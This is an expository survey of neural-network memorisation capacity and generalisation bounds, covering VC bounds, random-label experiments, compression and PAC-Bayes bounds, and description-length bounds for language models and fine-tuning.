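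A model may retain information about a passage even when the passage cannot be extracted. In some of Morris and colleagues' experiments, the membership test scored 0.97 although the model could not complete any of the passages. A model can also complete a passage correctly without having memorised it. When the training set was large and free of duplicates, models completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen, so they succeeded because the text was predictable.

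The order of training also matters. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the sequences halfway through training, the models forgot the first set but learned the second one faster. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new 100-bit sequences after seeing them once.

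## What capacity bounds say about generalisation

A network that can fit any labels on its training images could fit the correct ones without learning anything that applies to other images. A network generalises if it does nearly as well on new examples from the same source as on its training data. The usual measure is the gap between its training error and its true error, the probability that it gets a new example wrong. A limit on capacity implies a limit on this gap, but for networks of ordinary size the limit on the gap is usually too high to be useful.

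### The VC bound for the example network

Suppose that the N training examples are independent draws from one distribution. If we fix the parameters in advance, the training error is an average over N independent trials, so it is unlikely to be far from the true error. But training chooses the parameters after seeing the data, so a guarantee has to cover every setting at once. Vapnik and Chervonenkis dealt with the infinite number of settings by imagining a second sample of the same size. On the 2N inputs together, settings that give the same labels are interchangeable, and the growth function Π limits the number of different labellings. With probability at least 1 − q, the gap for every parameter setting is therefore at most

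√(8 · (ln Π(2N) + ln(4/q)) / N).

Later proofs improved this to order √((V + ln(1/q))/N), where V is the VC dimension.

For the example network and 60,000 images, setting V to P · L · log₂ P gives √(14.4 million / 60,000), or about 15. Setting V to the proved limit of 10.2 million gives about 13. The explicit formula gives 3.3, because 120,000 inputs have at most 2^120,000 labellings. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so all three bounds are vacuous.

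A lower estimate of the VC dimension would not help, because the network can fit any labels on 200,704 inputs in general position. Suppose the data are drawn uniformly from 200,704 such images. A sample of 60,000 covers at most 30 per cent of them. Some parameter setting labels every image in the sample correctly and every other image wrongly, so its training error is zero and its true error is at least 70 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Any bound that holds for every distribution and every parameter setting must allow for this case.

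We can also ask how many examples the bound would need. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) starts from a simpler bound for weights with a fixed number of bits. If the architecture can compute at most M classifiers, the true error exceeds the training error by at most √((ln M + ln(1/q))/(2N)). With 16-bit weights, ln M is at most about 2.96 million. The table uses the layered count for real weights and ignores the small terms in q.

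| Guaranteed gap | Examples needed, real weights | Examples needed, 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 million | 1.5 million |
| 0.5 | 323 million | 5.9 million |
| 0.1 | 10.1 billion | 148 million |

Much smaller networks have the same problem. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, point out that the VC dimension is usually at least the number of parameters, so a VC bound needs at least as many examples as parameters. On MNIST, a network with 72 units in a fully connected first layer already has too many parameters.

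### The argument from random labels

Experiments in which standard networks fitted random labels on CIFAR-10 showed that loose constants are only part of the problem. The next table gives the gap between training and test accuracy, in percentage points, for networks that Zhang and colleagues trained without data augmentation or weight decay.

| Network | Gap with true labels | Gap with random labels |
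|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 14 | 90 |
| Small AlexNet | 24 | 90 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 48 | 90 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 49 | 89 |

A bound that depends only on the architecture, the training method and the number of examples has the same value for true and random labels. Random labels are a legitimate data distribution, so for the Inception network the bound must be at least 90 points, and it cannot explain why the gap with true labels is only 14. The images are the same for both, so a bound that also depends on the inputs can still fail if it ignores the labels.

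This rules out the VC dimension of the full architecture as an explanation. It also rules out Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best parameter setting agrees, on average, with random labels on the given inputs. Measuring it is almost the same as running the random-label experiment, and it is close to its maximum of 1 for networks that fit all random labels.

Uniform stability fails for a similar reason. It measures the most that replacing one training example can change the loss on any example, over all data sets. A small value would therefore guarantee a small generalisation gap on random labels too. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht had earlier helped prove that gradient descent is uniformly stable if it makes few enough passes over the data. Zhang's experiments show that this result cannot extend to the many passes of ordinary training.

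Explicit regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage overfitting, doesn't account for the difference either. The Inception network generalised well without weight decay or data augmentation, reaching 85.8 per cent test accuracy. Adding weight decay alone raised this to 86.0 per cent, and augmentation with random crops raised accuracy by about three points.

Several kinds of explanation remain possible. Fitting random labels might require larger weights, leave inputs closer to the boundary between classes, or produce a network that takes more bits to describe. A bound that depends on one of these properties can differ between the two columns. Weaker, data-dependent forms of stability also remain possible explanations, although Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have found them hard to use. Even a VC-type bound could work for a smaller family of networks, if training on real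 data always produced a network in that family.

A successful explanation must also cover data sets in which only some of the labels have been replaced with random ones. When Zhang and colleagues trained networks on such data, the networks still reached zero training error, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

A bound that depends on the solution found by training is not necessarily useful. Dziugaite and Roy trained ReLU networks in the ordinary way and found that some of the best bounds based on weight size were vacuous. In a linear model on MNIST, preprocessing the images produced a solution with larger weights but fewer errors on new images.

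### A dead end or a baseline

*The paper that killed deep learning theory*, an essay published online about ten years after Zhang and colleagues' experiments, argues that the experiments ended the classical programme of deriving generalisation bounds from the complexity of a family of functions. If VC bounds were a good guide to practice, a network with even 100,000 parameters would be useless on new data. But by the mid-2010s, networks with tens of millions of parameters were solving problems such as ImageNet, on which other methods had made little progress. The experiments showed that networks can fit noise in practice as well as in principle, since training on random labels took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as training on true ones.

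The essay's author supports more theoretical research, but in the comments asks that any new approach offer either a clear new insight or interesting empirical results. A commenter agrees that VC dimension is largely defunct for deep learning, but replies that newer theories do not rely on it. For example, the neural tangent kernel reproduces some of the generalisation that networks show on MNIST, but not the method that trained networks find for modular addition. The commenter reports that mean-field theory, which studies very wide networks in a different limit, does reproduce that method, though part of this work was unpublished.

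Kratsios and colleagues give VC theory a more modest role. They treat finite sample complexity as a baseline: all standard feedforward architectures have it, so it is not a reason to choose one over another. They suggest comparing architectures by their symmetries, their built-in preferences for some functions over others, how well they scale and how easy they are to train.

A baseline still excludes some rules, such as "label 1 if sin(ax) > 0". No number of examples gives this rule a guarantee that holds for every distribution. For any number of examples N, the rule shatters some set of 100N inputs. If the data are uniform on that set, some value of a fits all N examples and is wrong on at least 99 per cent of the set.

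These two views are mostly compatible. The VC bound holds for the worst distribution and the worst parameter setting, and it is nearly the best possible bound for that case. The random-label experiments show that ordinary training on real images is far from this worst case. They give no reason to doubt the bound when N is much larger than V.

### A sample size from VC density

The VC dimension can be of order P², yet a network has only P numbers to adjust. Usvyatsov (2019), in *On Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, argues that the number of examples needed should therefore grow roughly in proportion to P. The argument uses VC density, the exponent of N in the growth function, which is at most P for every definable network. Putting N^P in place of the growth function in a textbook bound gives a sample size of

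(4P/(ε²q²)) · log(4P/(ε²q²))

for a gap of at most ε. The confidence term is expensive. When q is 0.01, the factor 1/q² is 10,000, whereas the usual bound contains only ln(1/q), which is 4.6. Usvyatsov's second formula avoids this:

K · (P log(2P/ε²) + log(4/q)) / ε².

Compared with the classical rate, it has an extra factor of order log(1/ε) and a constant K that depends on the network.

The first formula cannot hold for all networks, because its derivation leaves out the factor C in the growth function's upper bound, C · N^P. Koiran and Sontag's bit-extraction network is a counterexample. With ten million parameters, it shatters about 277 billion inputs, but for ε = q = ½ the formula requires fewer than 20 billion examples. If the data are uniform on the shattered inputs, that many examples cover at most about 7 per cent of them, so some parameter setting fits every example and is wrong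 on more than 90 per cent of the inputs.

The second formula has the same difficulty because K depends on C. Since log C can be of order P², K can cancel the whole improvement from P² to P log P. For the example network, the count with exponent P improves on the layered count only when N exceeds about 10^90, corresponding to a gap ε of around 10^−40. VC density describes how the sample size grows as ε shrinks towards zero for a fixed network, but it does not give a better guarantee at any practical error rate.

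Limited precision leads to linear growth more directly. Roi Livni, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Ohad Shamir proposed this option, which Usvyatsov calls somewhat unsatisfying because it relies on how computers store numbers. But it has no unknown constant, and it gives the much smaller sample sizes in the 16-bit column.

### Memorising with the fewest parameters

The VC dimension alone does not determine how well a network generalises, because a network can fit the data with very few parameters and still fail on new data. The constructions with order √N parameters work like lookup tables. For 60,000 images, the three-stage network divides a line into about 10^16 unit intervals and stores labels for 60,000 of them. A new image will almost certainly land in an interval with no stored label, and the network then outputs 0. If half of all images have label 0, its accuracy on new images is about 50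 per cent.

*Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) proves that networks that memorise their training data can fail to generalise, however large the training set is. The theorem assumes that inputs with different labels are at least some fixed distance apart and that the distribution is not too concentrated anywhere. For any training set size N, some network with order √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors, fits all the training data but has an accuracy of at most 51 per cent on the distribution. The proof modifies the three-stage construction so that as many unseen inputs as possible get the wrong label. Other networks of the same size may generalise well, so the theorem shows only that small size and a perfect fit do not guarantee generalisation.

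This does not contradict the VC bound, because a network with order √N parameters can have a VC dimension of order N. The ratio V/N therefore need not fall as the data set and the network grow together.

Narrow width can also prevent a memorising network from generalising. Yu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed width, there is a distribution, in a dimension larger than the width, on which every memorising network of that width is at most 51 per cent accurate. The theorem applies to all the constant-width constructions, whatever their depth.

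The VC bound works much better when the network stops growing with the sample. For each distribution with separated classes, there is a number P* such that P* parameters are enough to memorise a sample of any size, because once a sample is large enough, further examples fall close to earlier ones with the same label. A network with at most P* parameters that fits N examples generalises if N is at least of order P*², up to logarithms. The proof combines the VC bound with the limit of order P² on the VC dimension. Yu and colleagues also show that no memorising algorithm can guarantee generalisation for all these distributions from fewer than about P*² examples, again up to logarithms, so the VC bound gives nearly the right sample size in this setting.

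These networks are hard to find. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a memorising network with at most P* parameters. Yu and colleagues describe an efficient alternative that covers the training data with regions, each containing examples of only one label, and builds a network that gives each region its label. This network generalises once N is large enough, but the number of examples it needs can grow exponentially with the input dimension. It uses up to order N²d parameters, which is about 2.8 trillion for 60,000 images of 784 pixels if the constant is 1. On CIFAR-10, its test accuracy was lower than that of networks trained in the ordinary way.

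### The size that a particular data set needs

Memorisation capacity is defined for a fixed architecture and any data, but engineers usually start with the data and choose an architecture to suit it. In *Memorization With Neural Nets*, Dirksen, Finke and Genzel (2024) therefore ask how large a network must be to fit one given data set with its actual labels.

The method resembles the one for convolutional networks. Balls centred on some of the examples cover each class, and only those near the boundary between the classes have to be small. Let M₁ and M₂ be the numbers of balls for the two classes, and suppose that centres in different classes are at least δ apart and all inputs lie within distance R of the origin. A randomised algorithm then builds a threshold network with two hidden layers that fits the data. It runs in polynomial time, succeeds with high probability, and uses at most order

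R · (d + M₁) · (log(2M₁M₂)/δ + ω)

parameters, where ω measures the size of the balls relative to their distance from the other class.

This formula does not include the number of examples, and the result extends to infinite sets of inputs. The formula depends only logarithmically on the number of balls for one class, so a simple class surrounded by a complicated one can need only a small network.

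With random labels, M₁ can again be as large as the number of examples in its class, and the network must grow with the data. Unlike the VC dimension, this measure can therefore distinguish true labels from random ones. It concerns only the size of network that can fit the data, but if that size stays fixed as more data arrive, the VC bound for a network of that size eventually becomes small.

The interpolation threshold is the size at which a model first fits all its training data. Classical statistics predicts that test error falls as a model grows, because the model captures more of the pattern, and then rises as it starts to fit noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a second fall, which begins around the interpolation threshold. This double descent occurs in deep networks and many other models.

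Capacity results give an upper limit on the threshold. The example network is large enough to fit any labels on 60,000 images in general position, though training still has to find a solution. On real data with true labels, the threshold may be far lower.

The VC bound increases with P on both sides of the threshold, so it does not predict the second fall. A linear model shows how more parameters can help. With as many parameters as examples, the model usually has only one exact fit, which may need very large weights to reproduce the noise in the data. With more parameters it has many exact fits, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Adding a parameter cannot increase this minimum, because the old solution is still available with the new parameter set to zero. The larger model can therefore have a smoother fit, although the MNIST example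 above shows that smaller weights do not always mean fewer errors.

### Counting the bits in the solution

A bound can also depend on the network that training actually finds. Before seeing the data, we choose a code that assigns a string of bits to each possible classifier, such that no string is the beginning of another. We then allow a classifier with a string of ℓ bits a share 2^−ℓ of the total failure probability q. These shares add up to at most q. With probability at least 1 − q, the true error of every classifier therefore exceeds its training error by at most

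√((ℓ · ln 2 + ln(1/q)) / (2N)).

A classifier with a shorter description gets a better guarantee, and the classifiers that training does not choose have no effect on it. For 60,000 images, guaranteeing a gap below 0.5 requires a description shorter than about 43,000 bits, which is 1 per cent of the size of the example network's 16-bit file.

Such a bound does not promise low test error on random labels. At most 2^ℓ classifiers have descriptions of ℓ bits or fewer, and each fits only one of the 2^N labellings, so a classifier that fits N random labels almost always needs about N bits or more. The formula then gives a gap of about √(ln 2 / 2) ≈ 0.59 or more. Since the training error is zero, this is also the bound on test error, and it is higher than the 0.5 error rate of guessing.

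PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea from single classifiers to probability distributions over classifiers. If many nearby parameter settings fit the data about equally well, we can specify the weights less precisely and so use fewer bits. Dziugaite and Roy used this to prove the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with far more parameters than training examples. They started from the weights that ordinary training found and searched for a wide region around them in which the average error stayed low. On a two-class version of MNIST, they proved that a network with weights drawn at random from this region has a true error of at most 16 to 22 per cent, depending on the architecture. Testing on held-out images gave a bound of about 3 per cent.

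Lotfi and colleagues shortened the descriptions further. They started from random weights and let training move the weights only along a limited number of random directions. They then rounded the distance moved along each direction to one of a few values and compressed the result. The random directions require no bits because a fixed random-number generator can reproduce them. The table lists their upper bounds on the true error, in per cent.

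| Data set | Guessing | Code fixed in advance | Code based on part of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90 | 32.8 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 58.2 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 94.6 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 99.9 | 93.5 | 40.9 |

The bounds in the last column look far better, but Lotfi and colleagues argue that they explain less. When part of the training data determines the code, the bound leaves out most of the learning, and the rest of the data serves mainly as a test set. The bounds with a fixed code depend on the structure of the data. Shuffling the pixels of the CIFAR-10 images made the networks harder to compress and the bounds worse, while starting from a network trained on other images improved them.

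### Language models and fine-tuning

Language models are in some ways an easier case, because they often train on many more tokens than they have parameters. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, consider models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of computing power. They use a bound in which the gap in loss per token is about

C · ln v + (s + √2) · √C.

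Here C is the description length per training token in bits, multiplied by ln 2, v is the vocabulary size, and s reflects how much the loss varies. The formula gives these values for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens when s is left out.

| Description, bits per parameter | Gap in loss per token |
|---|---|
| 16 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.6 |

A model that gives every token the same probability has a loss of 10.8 on this scale. The best earlier bounds came from rounding a trained model's weights to 4 bits. Qiu and colleagues reach about 1 bit per parameter by describing how to train the model instead of listing its weights.

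In their method, a "student" model generates candidate training samples with a random-number generator that the receiver also has. A "teacher" model, trained on real data, selects one of them, and the student trains on it. The description records only which candidate the teacher selected. This takes few bits when the two models make similar predictions, because almost any candidate is then acceptable. The receiver can repeat the student's training from these records without the teacher or the real data. The length of the description therefore depends on how much the student learns from the teacher, not on how many parameters the student has.

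The bounds improve as models grow. At a fixed loss, larger models had shorter descriptions, and when trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they needed fewer bits per parameter, with the number falling roughly as a power of model size. If that trend continued indefinitely, the guaranteed gap would shrink to zero. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass. With more passes, the description grew faster than the training loss fell, so the bound predicts gradual overfitting.

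The method has limits. Its guarantee covers only the student, not the teacher, and calculating the description length requires training both. Transmitting a model this way could also take impractically long, because the encoding time grows exponentially with the difference between the two models' predictions. The description never gets shorter, even when the student forgets something it learned earlier.

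For fine-tuning, only the change to the original model needs a description, provided that the original model does not depend on the new data. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on tasks with automatically checkable answers. They separated the capacity used to search for a solution from the capacity counted in the bound. A teacher model with a large LoRA adapter first learned the task. A student model then learned to imitate the teacher by adjusting far fewer numbers, each rounded to one of five levels.

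On mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the resulting lower bounds on accuracy were 9 to 51 per cent above the original model's accuracy and within 6 to 11 per cent of the fine-tuned student's. In the first three areas, with roughly 450,000 training prompts, the length of the description lowered the accuracy bound by 0.07 to 0.08. By the formula for ℓ, a reduction of this size corresponds to a description of about 6,000 to 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte. An ordinary LoRA adapter on the same model gave only vacuous bounds.

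Zhu and colleagues caution that the bounds hold only for new prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts, and that nobody has shown that such small descriptions work for much larger models. It is also hard to verify that the original model is independent of their data, because the data include public collections such as MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, which the model may have been trained on.

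Guaranteeing a network's accuracy doesn't require a capacity bound. With 10,000 held-out images and a failure probability of q = 0.05, the true error of a finished network exceeds its measured test error by at most about 1.2 percentage points, whatever its capacity. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) compares held-out bounds with bounds based on description length, for adapters on models that grade other models' answers. Adapters whose description lengths differed by a factor of a thousand had similar held-out bounds if they performed similarly on the held-out data. Description length is useful for explaining why a network generalises, which a test score cannot do.

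### Why training finds simple solutions

Compression bounds show that a network with a short description generalises, but they don't explain why training would find such a network. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, compares a network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 MNIST images, to a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points. Both can fit their data in countless ways, most of which are wrong on new data, yet only the network usually generalises. Skalse regards generalisation from few examples as the real puzzle, because classical theory already explains what happens with unlimited data.

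Skalse argues that simple functions correspond to far more parameter settings than complicated ones. If we choose the weights at random, the probability of getting a given function is roughly 2^−K, where K is the length of its shortest description in bits. Skalse also argues that gradient descent behaves approximately like random sampling from the settings that fit the data, so it usually finds a simple function. If both claims hold, they explain why compression bounds work, since these bounds also assign a 2^−K share of the failure probability to each function with a K-bit description.

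Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory explains generalisation differently. In it, each solution has an effective number of parameters, which is lower where many directions in parameter space leave the function unchanged. With enough data, Bayesian learning favours solutions with a low effective number. Skalse objects that these solutions need not be simple, and describes a family of polynomials with 15 parameters in which a more complicated polynomial is supposed to have the lower effective number.

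A commenter on the essay questions whether that example works, but accepts that others could. The commenter argues that the theory measures how complex a function is for a given model to represent, which need not match the length of its shortest description. Skalse's own account also leaves open which measure of simplicity a given architecture favours, because the evidence fits many of them.
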